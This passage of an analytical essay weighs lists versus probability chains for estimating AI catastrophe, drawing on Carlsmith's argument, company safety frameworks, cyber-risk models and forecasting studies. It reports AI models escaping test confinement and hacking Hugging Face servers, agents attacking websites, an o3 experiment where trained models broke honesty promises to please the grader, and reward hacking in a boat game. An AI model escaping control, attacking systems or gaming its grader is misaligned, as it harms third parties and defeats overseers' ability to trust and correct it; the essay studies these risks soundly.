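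In a footnote, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that all five risks depend on AI becoming much more capable. This shared assumption makes little difference to the chance that at least one of them occurs. Suppose the assumption has a 50 percent chance of being true, and each risk can occur only if it is true, with a 10 percent chance in that case. Each risk then has a 5 percent chance overall, and the chance of at least one is 20.5 percent, compared with 22.6 percent if the five were independent. Supporters of racing already accept the assumption, so for them the relevant figure is 41 percent.

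They also suggest that the risks could be anti-correlated. If AI turns out to be easy to control, for example, someone may be more likely to misuse it. Anti-correlation would raise the total risk, since fewer of the catastrophes would overlap, but it would make alignment research less valuable. If solving alignment removes a 10 percent risk of takeover and raises the risk of misuse from 3 to 6 percent, it lowers the total by 7 percentage points instead of 10.

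The list's lack of weights is therefore a bigger weakness in the argument than independence. Alignment could fail to address four of the five risks and still be the best thing to work on, if the first risk is much larger than the others or much easier to reduce. The claim that alignment isn't enough is a good reply to someone who plans to race and rely on alignment alone, but it is a poor reason to move money out of alignment research.

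The list also can't show how much a country lowers the risk by choosing not to race, because that depends mostly on what its rival does. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent if two countries race, 18 percent if only one does, and 8 percent if neither does. When one country drops out, the risk falls by 2 points if its rival carries on and by 12 if its rival stops too.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's own table of payoffs has the same problem. Each country gets 3 if neither races. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1, which they lowered from 2 to account for the extra dangers. A country still does better by racing whatever its rival does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival doesn't race and 1 instead of 0 if the rival does. They stress that only the order of the numbers matters, and they are unsure whether a country should race if it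 is certain that its rival will. The many risks make racing look worse but don't settle the question by themselves, so their case against racing needs further claims, which they defend separately. They argue that winning may not bring domination, and that cooperation and deterrence can affect whether a rival races at all.

### A policy for each survival story

Cappelen and colleagues argue that their four survival stories call for different policies. If a technical plateau will save humanity, nobody has to prevent extinction, and safety research should focus on lesser harms such as misinformation. If alignment will save humanity, people should invest in technical alignment and perhaps also treat AI systems as partners, give them rights, and develop outer space so that humans and AI have less to fight over. If oversight will save humanity, people need better ways to detect and disable dangerous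 systems.

The advice for a cultural plateau is more surprising. A serious accident may be the most likely way to get a ban on dangerous research, so safety work that prevents accidents could also prevent the ban. In the paper's example, a safety tool stops a system that is about to destroy a small city. Because the city is spared, nobody intervenes, and a later system that can get around the tool destroys humanity. The paper suggests "accident leveraging", which means preparing to turn an accident into support for a ban, instead of concentrating on accident prevention. It says this may favor holding companies liable after an accident over requiring a license before release, because licensing prevents more accidents.

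They add that this doesn't make it wrong to prevent any particular accident. The example also assumes that a destroyed city would lead to a ban, though elsewhere they doubt that accidents of a likely size would be persuasive enough. It also assumes that nobody would react to the near miss, but their definition of accident leveraging includes near accidents, so people could stop the system and then publicize what it had tried to do.

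Some of the policies conflict. Treating AI systems as partners could make peaceful coexistence more likely but leave people less able to shut the systems down. If a new policy on AI rights raised the alignment fan's estimate of the chance of alignment from 50 to 55 percent but lowered the estimate for oversight from 40 to 35 percent, the estimated risk of destruction would fall only from 21.6 to 21.1 percent.

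Does it make sense to work on the story one finds most plausible? For the alignment fan, raising the chance of alignment by ten points lowers the risk by 4.3 points, and doing the same for a technical plateau lowers it by only 2.4. This favors the more plausible story if ten points cost the same for both. But a cheap way to make a ban more likely could beat an expensive improvement in alignment, even for someone who expects alignment to be what saves humanity. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that the best strategy also depends on how much people can change each story's chances, and they don't estimate this. (They add that if all four stories are going to fail, the best remaining strategy is to delay.)

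### Lists with chains inside them

Regulators and AI companies have mostly settled on a list of categories, with some analysis of the pathways within each. The European Union does this in a voluntary code that helps companies comply with its AI Act. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

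The code's safety chapter, which appears online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names four "systemic risks" that every developer of the most advanced models has to assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

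Companies must also look for further risks themselves, starting from five broad types, such as risks to public health and to fundamental rights. These types can overlap, according to the chapter. For each risk, a company writes scenarios, models how the harm could happen, and estimates its probability and severity, either as a number or with a word such as "moderate". The company then checks the AI model against tiers, which it must define mainly by what a model can do, and proceeds only if it judges the risk acceptable.

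This makes good use of both forms, since the list stops a company from forgetting loss of control and the scenarios make it think about how that would happen. But the code requires a company to judge whether a risk is acceptable, not where an extra dollar would do the most good. Suppose a company accepts risks of up to 1 percent. It has to reduce a risk of 1.1 percent but can leave one of 0.9 percent alone, even if a cheap fix would remove nearly all of it. The company must also judge whether the overall risk is acceptable, and the chapter leaves each company to explain how.

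The chapter has a separate list of sources of risk, such as weak security and poor human oversight, which can contribute to several categories of risk. This should help companies notice conditions that those categories have in common. The list doesn't include competition between developers, presumably because the chapter is about what a single company can assess in its own model.

The companies' own lists are similar but shorter. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, covers weapons, advanced cyberattacks and autonomous behavior, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and only tracks capabilities that meet five criteria. OpenAI's *Updating our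 Preparedness Framework* puts less understood dangers, including autonomous replication and nuclear risks, in a separate category for research, and moves persuasion out of the framework.

These entry rules are a crude kind of weighting. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers only harms that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. That is better than treating every danger equally, but it doesn't rank the dangers that qualify.

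Each tracked category has two thresholds, High and Critical. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out that the upcoming model Astra had critical cyber capabilities. The threshold alerted people to a specific danger, but they couldn't use it to estimate how likely an attack was or how much any safeguard would help.

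Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) pairs four thresholds with safeguards. Two concern help with chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems in a position to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely, and the last concerns automated research. The policy notes that automated AI research could make all the other threats develop very quickly. It is therefore both a risk on the list and a factor in the others, so slowing or securing it could reduce several risks at once.

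The policy also contains an argument about marginal risk reduction. Anthropic used to commit to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, because if one careful developer paused and the others didn't, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. This could be right, and a country that stops racing alone faces the same problem. But a company has an obvious interest in concluding that stopping would do little good. The argument depends on how competitors would respond, and neither a list of thresholds nor a chain of premises about one company's model includes an estimate of their response.

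Such choices also matter outside the companies. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says frameworks like these became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

### Putting numbers on one category

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, object that thresholds measure what a model can do instead of the harm it causes. Nobody can then know how much a safeguard reduces the risk, or whether it is enough. Their project, led by the organization SaferAI, models nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Each model estimates a yearly loss:

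expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

The model estimates the chance of success from a chain of steps, such as getting into a network and running malicious code, all of which the attacker has to complete. If a step can be done in several ways, the model can treat them as alternatives.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 groups each attempt 10 attacks a year, 5 percent succeed, and each success costs $200,000. The expected damage is $10 million. Now AI lets each group attempt 15 attacks and raises the success rate to 8 percent, so the damage rises to $24 million. Better defenses that bring the success rate back to 5 percent would save $9 million. Limits on AI access that bring the attempts back to 10 would save $8 million. A defender can compare these savings with what each measure costs, which is the calculation that a bare list or a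 threshold doesn't allow. (Doing both saves $14 million and not $17 million, because each measure is worth less once the other is in place.)

Murray and colleagues tried to avoid the usual problems with chains. They left out steps that an attack could succeed without, and sometimes left out evading defenses because the other steps already included it. They also point out that an attacker who has moved through a network once will find it easier to do so again, but they asked for one probability covering every use of a tactic to keep the questions manageable.

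In seven of the nine risk models, the AI systems available at the time raised the estimated risk. But the nine human experts estimated AI's effect for only one kind of attack, while language models playing the role of experts supplied estimates in large numbers. These simulated experts often predicted smaller increases than the humans did. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet, so for now the risk models are more useful for finding disagreements than for setting a budget.

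*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that nuclear engineers use to find the sequences of failures that could damage a reactor. Assessors start with a taxonomy of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and opportunities to act, which helps them avoid looking only at familiar dangers. They then trace pathways from these features to harm in society and combine the results in a report card.

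They estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, because there is too little data to be more precise. This works well for finding the largest risks but less well for choosing between modest improvements. If a band runs from 0.1 to 1 percent, an effort that cuts a risk from 0.8 to 0.4 percent halves the risk but leaves it in the same band.

Quantitative models are also easier to build for some categories than for others. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* tries to estimate risk from the results of biological tests, and cyberattacks have a long record. Loss of control has no precedent, as *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out, so early estimates must rely heavily on expert judgment. In the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post proposing models like SaferAI's,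 one reader guessed that asking experts directly about the outcome would work better than modeling the steps. The reply conceded that loss of control is very different from nuclear accidents and described a more qualitative approach to it. A funder who supports only work with a measurable effect would therefore tend to favor cyberattacks and bioweapons over loss of control, even if loss of control is the larger danger.

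## Which form responds better to new evidence

With a chain of premises, it is obvious how to update on new evidence. The reader changes the probability of the premise that the evidence bears on, then multiplies the probabilities again.

Suppose a reader decides that Carlsmith's premises about feasibility and incentives have come true, which is easier to believe in 2026 than in 2021. Those two credences rise from 65 and 80 percent to 100 percent. Multiplying the other four (0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95) gives 9.9 percent, nearly double the original estimate of 5.1 percent.

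Carlsmith chose the later credences on the assumption that the earlier premises would come true by 2070, without specifying how or exactly when. A reader who has watched them come true knows both, so they may need to revise the later credences.

His 40 percent for the step from a trillion dollars of damage to a permanent loss of human power could be a weighted average of two cases. In an invented example, someone puts the chance at 70 percent if AI improves very fast and 30 percent if it improves slowly, and gives fast progress a one in four chance. Once they learn whether progress is fast or slow, they would replace the 40 percent with 70 or 30 percent. If the first two premises are known to be true and the other probabilities stay the same, the total is 17 percent with fast progress and 7 percent with slow progress.

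Carlsmith wrote in 2021 that he focused less than some writers on a very rapid escalation of capabilities or on AI that improves itself, so news about speed could change his credences for the later premises a good deal. He has since announced that he published a shorter version of the report for the collection *Essays on Longtermism*. According to Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the shorter version keeps the six conditional premises and the 2070 deadline. Carlsmith later gave higher estimates but no new credences for the premises, so the 2021 credences are still the ones to update.

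### An alarming incident can lower the estimate

Suppose an AI system breaks out of a test and attacks another company's computers, and people stop it before it does much harm. This is evidence both that AI systems misbehave and that problems show up while people can still deal with them.

Bayes' rule gives the size of each effect. It multiplies the old probability of a claim by how likely the observation is if the claim is true, and divides by how likely the observation is overall. Assume that Carlsmith's first three premises hold. He then gives a 65 percent chance that deployed systems seek power and do a trillion dollars of damage. Suppose a contained incident has a 60 percent chance of happening first in worlds where that damage is coming, and a 30 percent chance in worlds where it isn't. After the incident:

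P(damage | incident) = (0.65 × 0.60) ÷ (0.65 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.30) = 79 percent

Now take the worlds where the damage is coming. An early, containable incident is probably more common in those where humanity recovers. Suppose its chance is 70 percent there and 45 percent where humanity loses power, which averages out to the same 60 percent. Then:

P(loss of power | damage and incident) = (0.40 × 0.45) ÷ 0.60 = 30 percent

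The chance of both falls from 26 percent to 24, although the incident made large-scale damage more likely.

How people respond to the incident can matter much more. Suppose a serious response has an 80 percent chance of happening in the worlds that recover and a 30 percent chance in the worlds that lose power. Suppose also that the response is not evidence for or against the damage coming.

| | Before the incident | After it | After a serious response | After no serious response |
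|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| Humanity then loses power | 40% | 30% | 14% | 60% |
| Both | 26% | 24% | 11% | 47% |

Something like this happened in July 2026, as Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, recounted. During internal testing, two of OpenAI's models escaped confinement and hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a large platform that hosts AI models. The incident makes Carlsmith's premise more likely but doesn't make it true, because the models were still in testing and the damage was nowhere near a trillion dollars.

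The incident's implications for correction are less clear. Platformer reported that a 91-page investigation set off a debate about whether lawmakers should do more to control the pace of AI development, but debate alone doesn't fix anything. AI agents have since attacked a German wiki, a gym booking website and an Australian government healthcare site, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. None of these attacks did significant damage. They could mean that companies haven't fixed the problem, or that people now look harder for such attacks and report more of them.

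### Faster AI research at Anthropic

Staff from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, and were confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

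The public evidence is mainly an index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Other reasonable analyses of the data put that ratio between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgment.

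Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, considers it the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years, much bigger than the Hugging Face attack. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better algorithms, so if computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both experiments and researchers' work. If the two matter equally, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra's own guess is about ten times. This is a rough model, though Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

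The finding supports the feasibility premise in Carlsmith's chain, but adds nothing there for a reader who already treats that premise as settled. It matters more for the step from a trillion dollars of damage to a permanent loss of power, because faster progress leaves less time between a bad accident and the arrival of systems that nobody can stop. Raising the credence in that step from 40 to 50 percent would raise the chain's total probability from 9.9 to 12.4 percent. AI might speed up safety research just as much, which would help with the difficulty premise, but legislatures and courts wouldn't speed up to match a laboratory working ten times faster.

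The size of the update also depends on what someone expected. People who saw a result coming should update less, because they have already taken it into account. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz had already expected rapid acceleration and changed his view only a little.

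### Models that follow the grader

In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. Researchers at OpenAI and the safety laboratory Apollo Research tested whether this teaches models to pursue the grader's approval instead of what their developers want (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). They used an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

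They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, while the other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. They then gave each copy coding tasks in which it could either keep an explicit promise to be honest or break it to finish the work.

| | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty |
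|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The late version mostly did what the grader was supposed to want, even when the leadership wanted the opposite. The gap between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the training run.

This is evidence for the premise that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive. When the grader rewards good behavior, a model that follows the grader acts just like one that shares its developers' aims, so it can pass their safety tests. Højmark and colleagues doubt that more varied training would solve this, since following the grader works in almost any training task.

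But developers normally put a model through safety training before they release it, and the trend was stronger in some tasks than in others. The experiment also gives developers a new way to detect the problem, which could make safe systems easier to build.

It is weaker evidence for the premise that deployed systems will seek power, because wanting a good score is very different from wanting to rule the world. Thorstad makes a similar point about misalignment in general. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank to get it, and hardly anyone tries to take over the world. Examples of AI systems with slightly wrong goals don't show that any system would accept the permanent loss of human power to achieve its goals.

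Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give every living person a tumor to speed up research if it were a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The o3 experiment makes that answer less reassuring, because a model that had only learned what graders like would presumably refuse too.

### What a reassuring finding is worth

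On the same day as its assessment of Anthropic's research, METR published a review of part of the company's August risk report, based on the same unusual access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low, but adds that those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's other assessment found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers saw signs that this might come soon.

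These findings lower the chance that AI systems from the summer of 2026 would seek power on a large scale and succeed. Carlsmith asks about the whole period up to 2070, so how much the findings should lower his overall probability depends on when someone expects the danger to arise.

Suppose two people each put the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent. One spreads it evenly over the 44 years to 2070, and the other over the next three years. After one year without a catastrophe, the first should lower the estimate to 9.8 percent and the second to 6.9 percent. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential takeover within 6 to 12 months. If no takeover happens in that time, someone who agrees with Christiano will have to revise their estimate much more than someone who thinks the risk lies mainly in the 2050s.

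Two careful readers can accept all of these findings and still reach very different estimates. Suppose both treat feasibility and incentives as settled. One gives more weight to the o3 experiment and the faster research, and assigns the remaining premises 55, 70, 50 and 95 percent, which multiply to 18 percent. The other gives more weight to Thorstad's argument and METR's low estimate of current risk, and assigns 45, 50, 40 and 95 percent, which multiply to 8.6 percent. Comparing these estimates doesn't establish who is right, but it shows that the readers disagree most about whether deployed systems will seek power, so they can focus on that premise.

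### Updating a list

Updating a list is less straightforward than updating a chain of premises, because a list has no overall probability to recalculate. An editor can add an entry, split one in two, grade the evidence for each entry, or keep a record of incidents.

Adding or splitting entries in a list is only loosely tied to new evidence. After the Hugging Face attack, an editor might reasonably split "loss of control" into escapes during testing and escapes after release. The new list would be more useful to a company that wants to secure its tests. The split would probably also raise readers' estimates of the total risk, even if the editor had made it only for convenience. Splitting natural causes of death had this effect in Tversky and Koehler's experiment.

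Grading the strength of the evidence for each claim is more informative. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (Hadshar, 2023) found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals. For example, OpenAI rewarded an agent for hitting targets in a boat-racing game, and the agent went in circles, crashing and catching fire, instead of finishing the race. The review found more speculative evidence that systems learn the wrong goal even when their training rewards the right one. It found strong theoretical arguments for power-seeking, but no public examples of AI systems seeking power because of misaligned goals.

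Someone grading the same claims in late 2026 would have more evidence. The o3 experiment shows models following a grader against their developers' wishes, and the Hugging Face attack is at least a candidate for the missing example of power-seeking. An editor could raise both grades without deciding how likely a catastrophe is. This makes the grades easier to update, but it also means they don't provide an estimate of that likelihood.

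(Hadshar's claims are steps in an argument much like Carlsmith's, so grading works for a chain too. It might even be a good habit to print a grade beside each probability, since 40 percent based on a great deal of evidence will usually move less than 40 percent based on almost none.)

New evidence affects people less if their view was never based on that kind of evidence. Hadshar interviewed six researchers who work on existential risk from AI. One put about 60 percent of the weight on theoretical arguments and 40 percent on examples. Another agreed that the details of what current systems can do weren't very important to their worldview. Someone who thinks this way has little reason to become more worried after the Hugging Face attack, or less worried after METR's review.

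### Would anything remove an entry?

Editors sometimes remove a risk from a list for reasons unrelated to evidence. The International AI Safety Report dropped environmental effects in 2026 to narrow its scope, but a reader could easily have mistaken the removal for a sign that the risk had shrunk.

Evidence can in principle remove an entry from a list of risks, but this is hard when the entry claims only that something could happen. Ten years without a disaster wouldn't be enough, because one could still come in the eleventh. Unlike "rogue AI", the millennium bug was tied to a date, so it dropped off lists of risks once computers had got through the first weeks of 2000 and little was left to fear.

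An editor of a list of AI risks could specify what evidence would lower an entry's ranking. For example, the editor might commit to moving an entry to a lower tier if, by 2032, independent testers have found no system that resists shutdown in realistic conditions. That finding wouldn't prove the danger unreal, but the commitment would allow reassuring evidence to change the list.

New evidence can weaken a chain much more than a list. If somebody found a cheap and reliable way to build safe systems, a reader might cut the difficulty premise from 40 to 2 percent, and the chain's total would drop from 9.9 to 0.5 percent. The risk from people who misuse AI would remain.

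### What skeptics and worriers said would change their minds

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk for the study *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The eleven skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts on AI or related subjects. The eleven concerned participants were all such experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism community had recommended them. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

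Neither group changed its forecast much. The skeptics' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap between the groups, because each could summarize the other's arguments well.

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them said they were less worried because policymakers and the public had reacted to OpenAI's release of GPT-4 that March by paying more attention to AI risk, which had little to do with the skeptics.

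The main task was to find "cruxes", questions with answers by 2030 that would change people's minds the most. To measure a crux, the organizers asked what each person would believe after either answer. In one of their illustrations, a concerned participant starts at 25 percent and thinks a certain hopeful event has a 20 percent chance. The risk would be 6.2 percent if it happens and 29.7 percent if it doesn't. These have to average out to the starting point:

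0.20 × 6.2 + 0.80 × 29.7 = 25 percent

If they didn't, the participant would already expect to change their mind in a particular direction, and ought to do so now.

The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar organization would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would worry the skeptics, who wanted demonstrations rather than theory, while its absence would reassure the concerned group, because years of progress would have passed without the danger appearing. Even so, the participants' answers implied that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points on average.

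The groups' other top questions mostly differed. The concerned group cared most about progress in alignment research, while the skeptics cared about lethal technologies and about AI systems that seek power and do harm. The Hugging Face attack is close to what the skeptics had in mind, though breaking into a company's servers isn't the same as an AI system copying itself or avoiding shutdown. Economic growth and progress in many AI capabilities were weak cruxes for both groups, though people often argue about them.

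The concerned participants and the skeptics both gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow and when. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, not far below the concerned group's 40 percent.

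The institute couldn't say what anyone would believe after two cruxes came true together, because it hadn't asked how the questions were related. Its work on conditional trees is meant to help with this by using experts' forecasts to build a tree of conditional probabilities that is as informative as possible about AI risk. A fork in the tree can be any event whose outcome would change the estimate, such as whether governments respond seriously to an incident. Unlike Carlsmith's premises, it doesn't have to be a step toward disaster.

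Writing down these conditional forecasts in advance makes it harder to explain away contrary evidence later. But people find it hard to imagine how much an event will change their minds, which was probably the problem with Silver's forecast about Trump. A real demonstration of dangerous AI may shake the skeptics more than they predicted in 2023, and a quiet decade may relieve the concerned group more than they predicted.
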